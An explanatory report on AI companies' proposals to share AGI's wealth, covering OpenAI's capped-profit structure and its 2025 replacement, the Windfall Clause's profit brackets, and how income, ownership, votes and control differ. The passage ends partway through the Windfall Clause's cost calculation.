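# Promises to Share AGI's Wealth and the Question of Company Power

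## What is being promised, and what worry it answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the companies trying to build it. Their leaders expect AGI to create enormous wealth, and since 2019 they and others have proposed plans to share that wealth beyond the companies' shareholders. The plans include a cap on investors' returns, pledges to give away extreme profits, regular cash payments to everyone, personal allotments of computing power, public investment funds and gifts of company stock. A few of these plans took legal form or paid out money, while others never went much further than a remark in an interview.

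### Why a few companies might end up with the gains

Most people live on wages. The rest of national income goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, buildings and machines. AGI could shift income from wages to capital, because employers have little reason to pay a salary if they can rent an AI system for less. The money would then go to the owners of the system and of the hardware it runs on. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a severe and a mild version of this shift. In the severe version, AGI combined with full robotics leaves many people without work, and those who had saved little cannot support themselves. In the mild version, many well-paid jobs remain, but capital's share of income still rises a great deal, and inequality rises with it.

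Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accepted much of this account. In an introduction to one of his essays, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution, Trillionaires*, an interviewer reads the essay as implying that AI will move huge amounts of wealth from labor to capital.

We can expect only a few owners because frontier AI is so expensive to develop. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes that this work takes resources on a scale new to modern industry. Few organizations can raise the money, so everyone else has to rent from those that can. Konwinski thinks the concentration results from the incentives of a few organizations and individuals, and that nobody designed it.

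How much of the value the leading companies would keep is uncertain. If several of them sell similarly good systems, competition pushes prices down and customers keep much of the benefit. If one company pulls far ahead, it can charge far more, so its promises to share matter more.

The first worry is that most people will end up poor, or at least dependent on someone else's generosity. The second is that a few people will end up deciding for everyone. This second worry is about company power, meaning an AI company's ability to make decisions that bind or strongly affect people who have no say in them. AI companies already decide what their models refuse to do, when to release a new one and who may use it. Such choices resemble public policy more closely as more of the economy and government runs on those models.

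In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites the American Gilded Age and the East India Company as precedents in which companies captured the state or took on some of its functions. He is describing a danger that his own company might pose. Konwinski grants that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system".

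People often treat the two worries as one, with some reason. The blogger manton (2025) quotes an older post in which Altman wrote that automation would by default "concentrate wealth (and therefore power) in a tiny number of hands". If so, spreading the wealth might spread the power too. But that depends on what kind of wealth people receive, because a controlling block of stock lets its holder replace a chief executive and a monthly check does not.

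### Income, ownership, votes and decisions

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder gets a portion of any profit the company pays out (a dividend) and of the proceeds if someone buys the company. A vote is a shareholder's right to help elect the directors and to approve major changes such as a merger. Usually one share carries one vote, but the law lets companies issue some shares with many votes each and others with none. These terms let us distinguish four things that an AI company could share with the public.

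Income is a claim to money, such as a dividend or a monthly payment, and a person can have it without owning anything. For example, someone could have a right to a basic income funded by a tax on AI companies without owning shares in them.

Ownership means holding the asset itself. An owner gains when the company becomes more valuable, even in a year when it pays no dividend, and can often sell the stake or leave it to heirs. An owner of non-voting shares has these benefits but cannot vote on general company matters.

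Votes determine who sits on a company's board, and people can hold them without a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no such stake who can select and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority.

The votes are ultimately a way to influence decisions. Control here means the practical ability to decide what a company builds, releases and refuses, and who gets access. Executives exercise it day to day, under a board that can dismiss them. Governments can take part of it without buying shares, as aviation regulators do when they ground an aircraft.

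Trammell and Ho similarly rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give citizens. Basic income ranks low, because its recipients can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A state investment fund ranks higher, since the state can also act as a shareholder, and giving each citizen their own shares ranks higher still. Trammell and Ho caution, however, that a democratically run fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of small, scattered holdings would, and that it matters a good deal whether the shares carry votes at all.

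### An invented company

Imagine a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion that earns $50 billion a year in profit. Its founders own 1% of the shares but hold 50.1% of the votes through a special class of stock. A public fund owns 5% of the company in non-voting shares. Other investors own the remaining 94% and hold the other 49.9% of the votes. For simplicity, every share has the same price and the company pays out all its profit as dividends.

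| Holder | Ownership | Value of stake | Yearly income | Votes | Influence on what the company releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 50.1% | Choose the directors, who choose the executives |
| Public fund | 5% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | None | None as a shareholder |
| Other investors | 94% | $940 billion | $47 billion | 49.9% | Lose to the founders in any contested election |

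The fund collects five times as much as the founders. Its $2.5 billion a year is a very large budget for a charity, but divided among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, it comes to about $7 each. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than eighty times the company's entire profit. Even the $7 depends on the board, which may spend the profit on data centers instead of paying a dividend. The fund would then have no income from its valuable stake unless it sold shares.

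Suppose the company has finished a powerful new model that some of its staff think is unsafe, but the founders want to release it. Shareholders do not normally vote on product releases. The executives decide, and the board can overrule or dismiss them. The founders elect the board because they hold 50.1% of the votes. The fund's managers can object, but they could not outvote the founders even if every other investor joined them.

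Changing the terms one at a time makes it clearer what each of them does:

- Raise the fund's stake from 5% to 40%, still without votes. Its income goes up to $20 billion a year and its influence on the release stays at zero.
- Give the fund's original 5% ordinary voting rights, but leave the founders their 50.1%. The fund now casts about 2.5% of the votes and loses with everyone else.
- Abolish the founders' special stock, so that every share has one vote. The founders lose control, and it goes to the investors who own 94%. The public fund has 5%.
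- Leave all the shares alone and pass a law that lets a government agency block unsafe models. Nobody's dividend changes on the day the law passes, yet the founders can no longer decide on the release alone.

A gift of stock can therefore be generous without affecting who makes decisions. Ownership can still matter for control, because the founders' power in this company rests on particular voting rules. A public fund with a majority of the votes would have far more control than one with 5% of the stock and no votes.

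### Which problem the leaders had in mind

AI company leaders have offered to share the gains from AGI in answer to three problems: job loss, inequality and concentrated power. They sometimes conflate these problems, and their critics do so more often.

Amodei has spoken most directly about job loss. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, he suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own, whose proceeds would offset lost jobs. (A token is the small unit of text in which AI companies measure use of their models.) In his June 2026 essay, he writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He says a basic income could provide it, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or by a higher tax on capital gains, and mentions capital accounts for everyone as another possibility.

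The policy framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes such support depend on how high unemployment rises. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* that the framework has three levels of unemployment: 5%, 10%, and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The rate at the time was 4.3%. At 10%, the company's priority is expanded unemployment insurance. The framework includes basic income and sovereign wealth models only at the unprecedented level.

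Amodei discusses company power in a different part of the essay. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with AI on their own. To restrain companies, he proposes regulation, including a government power to block dangerous models, and more separation of powers inside the companies, citing Anthropic's trust as an example. He offers basic income as a remedy for lost work and the inequality that would come with it, not as a check on companies, so it would be wrong to attribute to him the claim that it is Anthropic's answer to company power. Readers can still question whether the remedies he does propose for company power are strong enough.

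Anthropic's offer of stock needs the same care. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and gave AI's effect on workers as an example of what the fund might address. Two days later, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that leading AI companies, then preparing to sell shares on the stock market, were presenting such plans as imperative because of the disruption to jobs and livelihoods.

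Other statements are about inequality more broadly. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes Amodei telling Axios in January 2026 that "We have enormous wealth, but distribution is a problem". He expected AI to create trillionaires and argued for taxation, partly because he thought extreme inequality would provoke unrest. In spring 2026 Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI at its start and now runs the rocket and AI company SpaceX, promoted "Universal HIGH INCOME". By this he meant a high standard of living for everyone, paid for by productivity gains so large that scarcity disappears. This promise is about living standards, and it could be kept even if a handful of people owned all the machines.

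At about the same time, according to Weeks, Altman said that he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once had, and that he now preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". On June 8, 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out three main goals for OpenAI, one of which was to speed up economic growth while working to ensure that "the gains are widely shared". Altman had also met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public stake in AI companies, according to Huamani. President Trump told reporters on June 10 that he would soon talk with AI executives about "giving back" to the public.

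Weeks sees the offers from Altman and Musk as an extension of company power. She argues that the benefits would run through infrastructure the companies own, and that people would receive them as customers, whereas they would receive a tax-funded payment as citizens. This is a strong objection to an allotment of computing power supplied by OpenAI. It is weaker against a public wealth fund that a legislature sets up and controls, and Weeks herself considers Norway's state fund a good model.

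Altman has said more about concentrated power than Amodei or Musk, at least in public posts, and he has grown more explicit. In February 2025, he wrote in *Three Observations* that the approach of AGI called for a trend towards "individual empowerment". A year later, at the AI Impact Summit, he said that data centers might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. Sharma's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* summarizes Altman's conclusion as a case for democratized AI over concentrated control.

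Altman's best-known remark on the subject comes from a blog post he wrote on April 10, 2026, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. To explain years of bitter conflict between AI companies, he compared the wish to be the one who controls AGI to the "ring of power" from *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts those who hold it. News reports spread the idea that he had compared the ring to AGI, but PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying "I don’t mean that AGI is the ring itself".

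Altman's solution, quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". He named two ways to do this, empowering individuals and making sure that the democratic system stays in control. Neither is a payment, and he doesn't mention dividends in that passage. Elsewhere in the post, he does address wealth, calling work towards "prosperity for everyone" a moral obligation, as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

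Altman held this position in the months that followed. In *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman (2026) described one future in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and another in which people hold power in a decentralized way. He wrote that democratic processes, and not AI labs alone, should settle the key decisions about AI. The document lists "universal prosperity" as a separate principle. The June post with Jakub Pachocki comes closest to joining the two ideas by rejecting a future in which a few institutions control "most of the capability and most of the upside". In August, he said that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In September, he called fears about AI power justified, according to Constantin (2026) in *“The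 world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*.

Altman most often offers access to AI as the answer to concentrated power, but access doesn't fit neatly into the four-way distinction. A very capable AI system is valuable to the person who receives it, perhaps more so than a cash payment, and they can use it to start a business or contest a legal decision. But OpenAI still decides what the system will do, what it costs and when to withdraw it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* raises this objection, arguing that OpenAI could give everyone access and still be a central provider.

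Altman's other remedy, democratic control, would give the public a say in decisions, so the test is how OpenAI behaves when legislatures act. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* contrasts his statement that the democratic process should remain "more powerful than companies" with OpenAI's lobbying against a California AI safety bill and its efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic. The lobbying shows that a general commitment to democracy leaves OpenAI free to fight most of the rules that would bind it. Altman may still have been sincere, since a company can oppose a particular bill and accept the legislature's authority.

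In one statement, Amodei links wealth and power as closely as Altman ever has. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which cyanbane quotes at length, he wrote that those at the forefront of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". The next month, Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei was uneasy about the sudden and accidental concentration of power in the industry. His use of "both" in the essay suggests that he sees two separate gifts. Anthropic has now put a percentage on its offer of wealth. Its offer of power is harder to measure and consists mainly of the trust's right to choose directors and the company's support for binding regulation.

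### The proposals by date

| Date | Proposal | What it would share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | OpenAI caps investors' returns, with the excess due to its nonprofit | Income |
| 2020 | Windfall Clause: AI firms bind themselves to give away part of any extreme profits | Income |
| 2020–2023 | Altman supports a study of unconditional monthly cash | Income |
| 2024 | Altman suggests "universal basic compute", a share of computing capacity for everyone | Use of computing power, which people could also sell |
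| May 2025 | Amodei suggests a token tax on AI companies | Income |
| April 2026 | An OpenAI policy paper proposes a public wealth fund | Ownership through the fund, and income |
| Spring 2026 | Musk promotes "universal high income" | Income |
| June 2026 | Amodei proposes long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor | Income, possibly ownership through capital accounts |
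| By June 2026 | Altman and Sanders discuss a public stake in AI companies | Ownership; votes would depend on the terms |
| October 2026 | Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund that it wholly owns | Money, through donations or direct payments |

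## Limits on investors' returns: OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns is the oldest of these promises and was legally binding for six years. Each investor could earn up to an agreed limit, and any returns above it belonged to a charity. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, while it was still spending far more than it earned.

### How the 2019 structure worked

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, which can accept donations but has no shares to sell. By 2019 its leaders expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and they wanted investors to supply the money. In *OpenAI LP*, a post of March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a limited partnership under the nonprofit. The nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business, and investors and employees were limited partners, who hold a financial stake in it.

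Each investor agreed with OpenAI beforehand to cap their returns at a multiple of what they put in. If the company did well, the investor would receive a share of the returns until they reached the cap, and any further money would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after $1 billion in returns. Some people already worried that a company with such a high cap would behave like any other AI startup.

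The famous 100x cap applied only to that first round. OpenAI expected to agree on lower multiples later, as the risk to investors fell. Microsoft, which became a partner in July 2019, was not in the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, notes that OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor. He also quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors.

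Separate rules gave the nonprofit's board control of the company. The company's first legal duty was to OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its principles. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the board's members could hold a stake in the company. When a decision might set investors' interests against the mission, such as one about payouts, only members without a stake could vote.

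OpenAI could have changed or removed the profit cap and kept the same board in charge. Investors would have earned less with a cap of twice their investment, and might have earned far more with no cap.

### What the nonprofit was owed

To find an investor's cap in dollars, multiply the sum invested by the agreed multiple. Let *C* be the total of all these caps and *R* the total returns that the company ever pays out. The nonprofit then receives

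*N* = *R* − *C* if *R* is greater than *C*, and nothing otherwise.

This simplifies the contracts slightly by treating the nonprofit as the last to be paid and ignoring any ordinary stake it also held, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2%.

Suppose investors put in $1 billion, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, so that *C* is $100 billion. If the company pays out $60 billion over its life, the investors take all of it. If it pays out $150 billion, they take $100 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $50 billion, as it would any further payout. This is why Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, could write in 2019 that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

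Later rounds can matter more than the first, even at much lower multiples, because they are so much larger. If a company raises $100 million with returns capped at 100 times, then $1 billion at 20 times, then $10 billion at 6 times, the three caps are $10 billion, $20 billion and $60 billion. The investors with the lowest multiple have two thirds of the $90 billion that comes ahead of the nonprofit. Each new round therefore increases the amount that investors can receive before the nonprofit gets anything, although it also pays for growth that might one day produce enough profit to reach the nonprofit.

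According to Stein-Perlman, The Information and The Economist both reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and OpenAI never acknowledged the change. If the reports were right, a multiple of 100 would have become about 249 after five years and about 619 after ten (100 × 1.2¹⁰). The investors' $1 billion would then have entitled them to about $619 billion, and in the example above the nonprofit would have received nothing from returns of $150 billion.

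A cap that rises by 20% a year may never limit investors' returns, because an investment would have to grow faster than that for years to reach it. The cap would still have served its original purpose of limiting returns from an explosive success, but a company with strong, less extreme growth could have gone on paying its investors indefinitely.

One possible motive for the change was that by 2025 early investors were nearing a limit that had seemed almost theoretical in 2019. A reader's comment under *Four predictions about OpenAI’s plans to retain nonprofit* points out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its later valuation of $300 billion would already have brought first-round investors to 100 times their money. This somewhat overstates their gains, because a company's valuation also rises when it sells new shares, and those sales reduce earlier investors' percentage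 of the company.

### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it planned to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Fortune (2024) reported that the existing structure made it harder to raise more money. Under this first plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and become a charity for health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed the company to reconsider. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still planned to remove the cap on investors' returns.

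In a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, Altman explained why the company would replace its capped-profit structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services widely available, and might eventually need trillions. He argued that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies".

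Competition is a weaker reason to remove the cap than it seems. If many companies share the market, none of them is likely to earn enough to reach a very high cap, so investors would lose nothing by keeping it. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, raises this objection and infers that investors fought the caps because they now saw a real chance of reaching them. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago professor whom the newsletter quotes, argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money.

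Both objections fit the early investors best. An investor whose returns were capped at six times their investment could reach the cap if OpenAI became an ordinary success by the standards of large technology companies. A cap that low could deter investors even in a crowded market, so Altman's point about fundraising is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest, but it blamed the nonprofit's governance, most of which it later agreed to keep in some form. Existing investors clearly wanted the cap removed. According to Obsolete, they accepted OpenAI's new terms in return for its removal, so OpenAI did not have to pay back $26.6 billion.

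### What the nonprofit got instead

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025, exchanging all holders' existing claims on the company for ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

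The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares on terms set in advance. It will get these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that mark, the more shares it will get. OpenAI did not disclose how many. According to Obsolete, The Information cited a person involved in the discussions who thought the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a $5 trillion valuation.

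In the example with caps of $100 billion, the old rule pays *R* − 100 (in billions of dollars) once returns, *R*, exceed the caps. Under the new rule, a 26% stake pays 0.26 × *R* from the first dollar. The two rules pay the same amount when *R* = 100 ÷ 0.74, or about $135 billion.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's payout under the cap | Payout from a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Nothing | $15.6 billion |
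| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35.1 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $39 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The table leaves out the warrant, which would add to the last figure in the right-hand column, and assumes that the Foundation's share never shrinks. OpenAI's actual caps could have totaled much more than $100 billion. The break-even point is always about 1.35 times the total of the caps. If the caps totaled $619 billion, as they would for the same $1 billion after ten years of 20% increases, the break-even point would be about $837 billion.

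The old rule would have paid the nonprofit well only if OpenAI succeeded enormously. Suppose returns will be either $100 billion or $5 trillion. On average, the old rule pays the nonprofit more than its stake does if the chance of the larger outcome is above roughly 0.7%. A charity might still prefer the stake, because the old rule could easily leave it with nothing. It could also doubt that OpenAI would have reached $5 trillion with the caps in place, if Altman was right that they held back investment. But OpenAI's leaders have always told the public that enormous returns are a serious possibility, and the public gave up the most in that case.

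This loss is the main financial objection in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), signed by a former OpenAI employee and three advocates from outside organizations. The signatories, who had campaigned against the conversion, wrote that they would be pleased if the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, but they thought this unlikely and considered anything less a loss for the public. They could not compare the two values because OpenAI had disclosed neither the warrant's terms nor the details of the caps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. As quoted by Obsolete, he called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, partly because he thinks that control of the company alone should have earned the nonprofit 20% to 40% of it.

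Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant would reward haste. The Foundation earns the extra shares only if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years, so its directors have a financial reason to favor speed even when caution might be better for the public. The old structure had a similar flaw, since the nonprofit was to be paid only if OpenAI's returns became huge, but it had no such deadline.

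OpenAI defends the deal on grounds of timing and certainty. In September 2025, board chair Bret Taylor answered critics in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025), writing that the nonprofit would both control the company and share directly in its success. When the deal closed, he argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and that its stake would grow with the company. OpenAI also says that independent financial advisers assisted the board, which approved the terms unanimously.

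This is a fair answer to anyone who would rather fund medical research now than wait for profits that may never come, but it doesn't address what happens if they do come. OpenAI describes the Foundation as positioned to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft held slightly more of the company at closing, however, so the Foundation's position as largest beneficiary depends on the warrant or on Microsoft's share shrinking.

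### The right to appoint the board

The attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the recapitalization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people whom a nonprofit exists to benefit, and OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms on which the two offices agreed not to object. The main ones are about control:

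- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It has this right through a special class of stock, Class N, which its board may choose to give up.
- On matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
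- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but not sit on it. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to stay off that board.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

Both offices considered the financial terms. Delaware hired a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyze the transaction, and California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair to the nonprofit. Neither made OpenAI keep the cap. OpenAI replaced it, but the nonprofit kept its separate right to choose the board. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company and appoints all its directors through its Class N stock. Without that stock, it would have been one large shareholder among several, as OpenAI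 planned in December 2024.

The nonprofit's new right of control is nevertheless weaker than the old one. Before 2025 the nonprofit managed the business through its general partnership, and OpenAI had reserved governance of AGI for it. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit now has no special authority over AGI beyond its say on safety and its power over directors. The duty to put the mission first covers safety and security but does not explicitly extend to other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The signatories still judged the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

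They also found a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The size of the Foundation's stake does affect control here. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a dismissal with its 26%, other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to pass it. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need about 78%.

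The more serious doubt is about who uses these powers. At closing, the same people sat on both boards, apart from Kolter. Fortune (2025) had reported in May that this was likely. A Foundation director who thinks the company's board has put profit ahead of the mission would have to vote to discipline most of their own colleagues and probably themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His doubt about the nonprofit's control is harder to reject as a prediction than as a claim about the past, since the nonprofit's board did fire Altman in November 2023, although he was back within days.

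The attorneys general offer some protection against this. They can sue directors who neglect their duty to the mission, and California's memorandum provides for regular meetings with OpenAI. But the public has no vote at any level of the structure, so citizens who dislike the Foundation directors' choices depend on an attorney general agreeing with them.

### The Foundation in late 2026

In its first tax filing since the recapitalization, the Foundation valued its company stock at about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion as of the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had begun that year with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by assets.

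The OpenAI Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets. Nearly all of this, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organizations in a single round of grants in December, which the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes. The comparison with its assets is a little unfair, as the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months.

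The OpenAI Foundation's grantmaking sped up in 2026. In March, OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in disease research, the economic effects of AI, community programs and "AI resilience", meaning protection against harm from AI. Its first $100 million for the life sciences followed in April, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. In October, another $50 million went to 163 nonprofits, which the Foundation lists in *Supporting Communities* (2026). By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

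The Foundation therefore seems on course to meet its target for the year, but the target is modest. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion that Taylor promised for health and AI resilience would take 25 years to spend. If the OpenAI Foundation were legally a private foundation, US law would require it to distribute about 5% of its investment assets annually, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Almost all its wealth is in the stock of one company, which at the time of the recapitalization expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. Until that company pays dividends, the Foundation will mostly have to sell shares or borrow against them to make large grants, and selling them would reduce both its future income and its ability to block the dismissal of directors.

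According to the OpenAI Foundation's news page, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined "OpenAI's boards" in 2026, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board. If Christiano stays off the company's board, he and Kolter meet Delaware's requirement for two Foundation directors who don't sit on both boards. California, however, required the additional director to be someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025.

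## Commitments to give away extreme profits: the Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms bind themselves to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reached a historically unprecedented level. Each firm would sign a contract with an outside body, and any number of firms could do so. OpenAI's cap, by contrast, covered only OpenAI, which could replace it if its investors agreed. The researchers worked on the proposal at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and OpenAI was one of the funders.

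### A promise made before anyone has won

In a 2019 talk, O’Keefe traced the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* ends with a "common good principle" that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. The clause was meant to turn that principle into an obligation that a court could enforce.

Firms would sign the clause before anyone knew which of them, if any, would succeed. Each would then have only a small chance of ever owing a huge sum, so the promise would cost it little. A firm that had already pulled ahead would have much more to lose by signing.

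O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a windfall begins when a firm's annual profit before income tax reaches about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. They chose a relative threshold because a fixed dollar amount would mean less if AI made the world economy much larger.

The clause resembles a tax, but a firm would accept it voluntarily, and the money could go to people anywhere. Governments spend most of their tax revenue on their own citizens, which does little for countries that have no leading AI firm to tax. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want the clause to replace taxation, and they suggest that a well-designed global tax should supersede it. In 2020, they thought it more feasible to get promises from firms than to get governments to agree on such a tax.

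The Windfall Clause applies to a company's total annual profit, unlike OpenAI's cap, which applies to each investor's returns. In the version that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch, the firm always keeps at least half of each extra dollar of profit. The Clause is also legally binding, unlike ordinary corporate giving, which directors can stop when they like, or the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half their wealth.

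### How much a firm would owe

The "windfall function" determines how much a company owes based on its profit that year. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with brackets like those of an income tax. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its current level.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
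|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A firm whose profits equal 0.5% of world output earns $600 billion. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% on the remaining $480 billion, which is $4.8 billion, or 0.8% of its total profits.

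A firm with profits of 2% of world output earns $2.4 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the last $1.2 trillion. The total is $250.8 billion, about 10% of its profits. It owes 52 times as much as the first firm on four times the profits. Its payment would come to about $30 per person if divided equally among everyone in the world.

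O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above 0.1%. The second bracket's 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Its main purpose is to get firms used to paying, and to provide evidence that they meant to be bound, before the sums become large.

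Profit is an awkward trigger, however. Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, objects that profits are "pliable": firms can shift, hide or reinvest them. She concludes in *The Missing Institution* that the original clause is probably insufficient. A company that spends its revenue on research and computing power can grow for years while reporting little or no profit, as OpenAI has. By then it could have a great deal of power over the public and still owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues considered using the company's stock market value instead. That is harder to push down without angering shareholders, but a firm might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

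### Why a firm might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a company that signs the clause to gain goodwill from customers, employees and governments. The company might recruit more easily, since many AI researchers prefer to work for firms they consider responsible. One study they cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Governments might also be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that had promised to share its profits.

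They found a colonial precedent for this last motive. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much money from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the profits.

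The directors of an American company must act in its interest, so they need to show that these benefits are worth the cost. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the cost as it looked on the day of signing. In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount future payments at 10% a year. In billions of dollars, the expected cost in 2019 is

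0.01 × 488 × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ 0.65.

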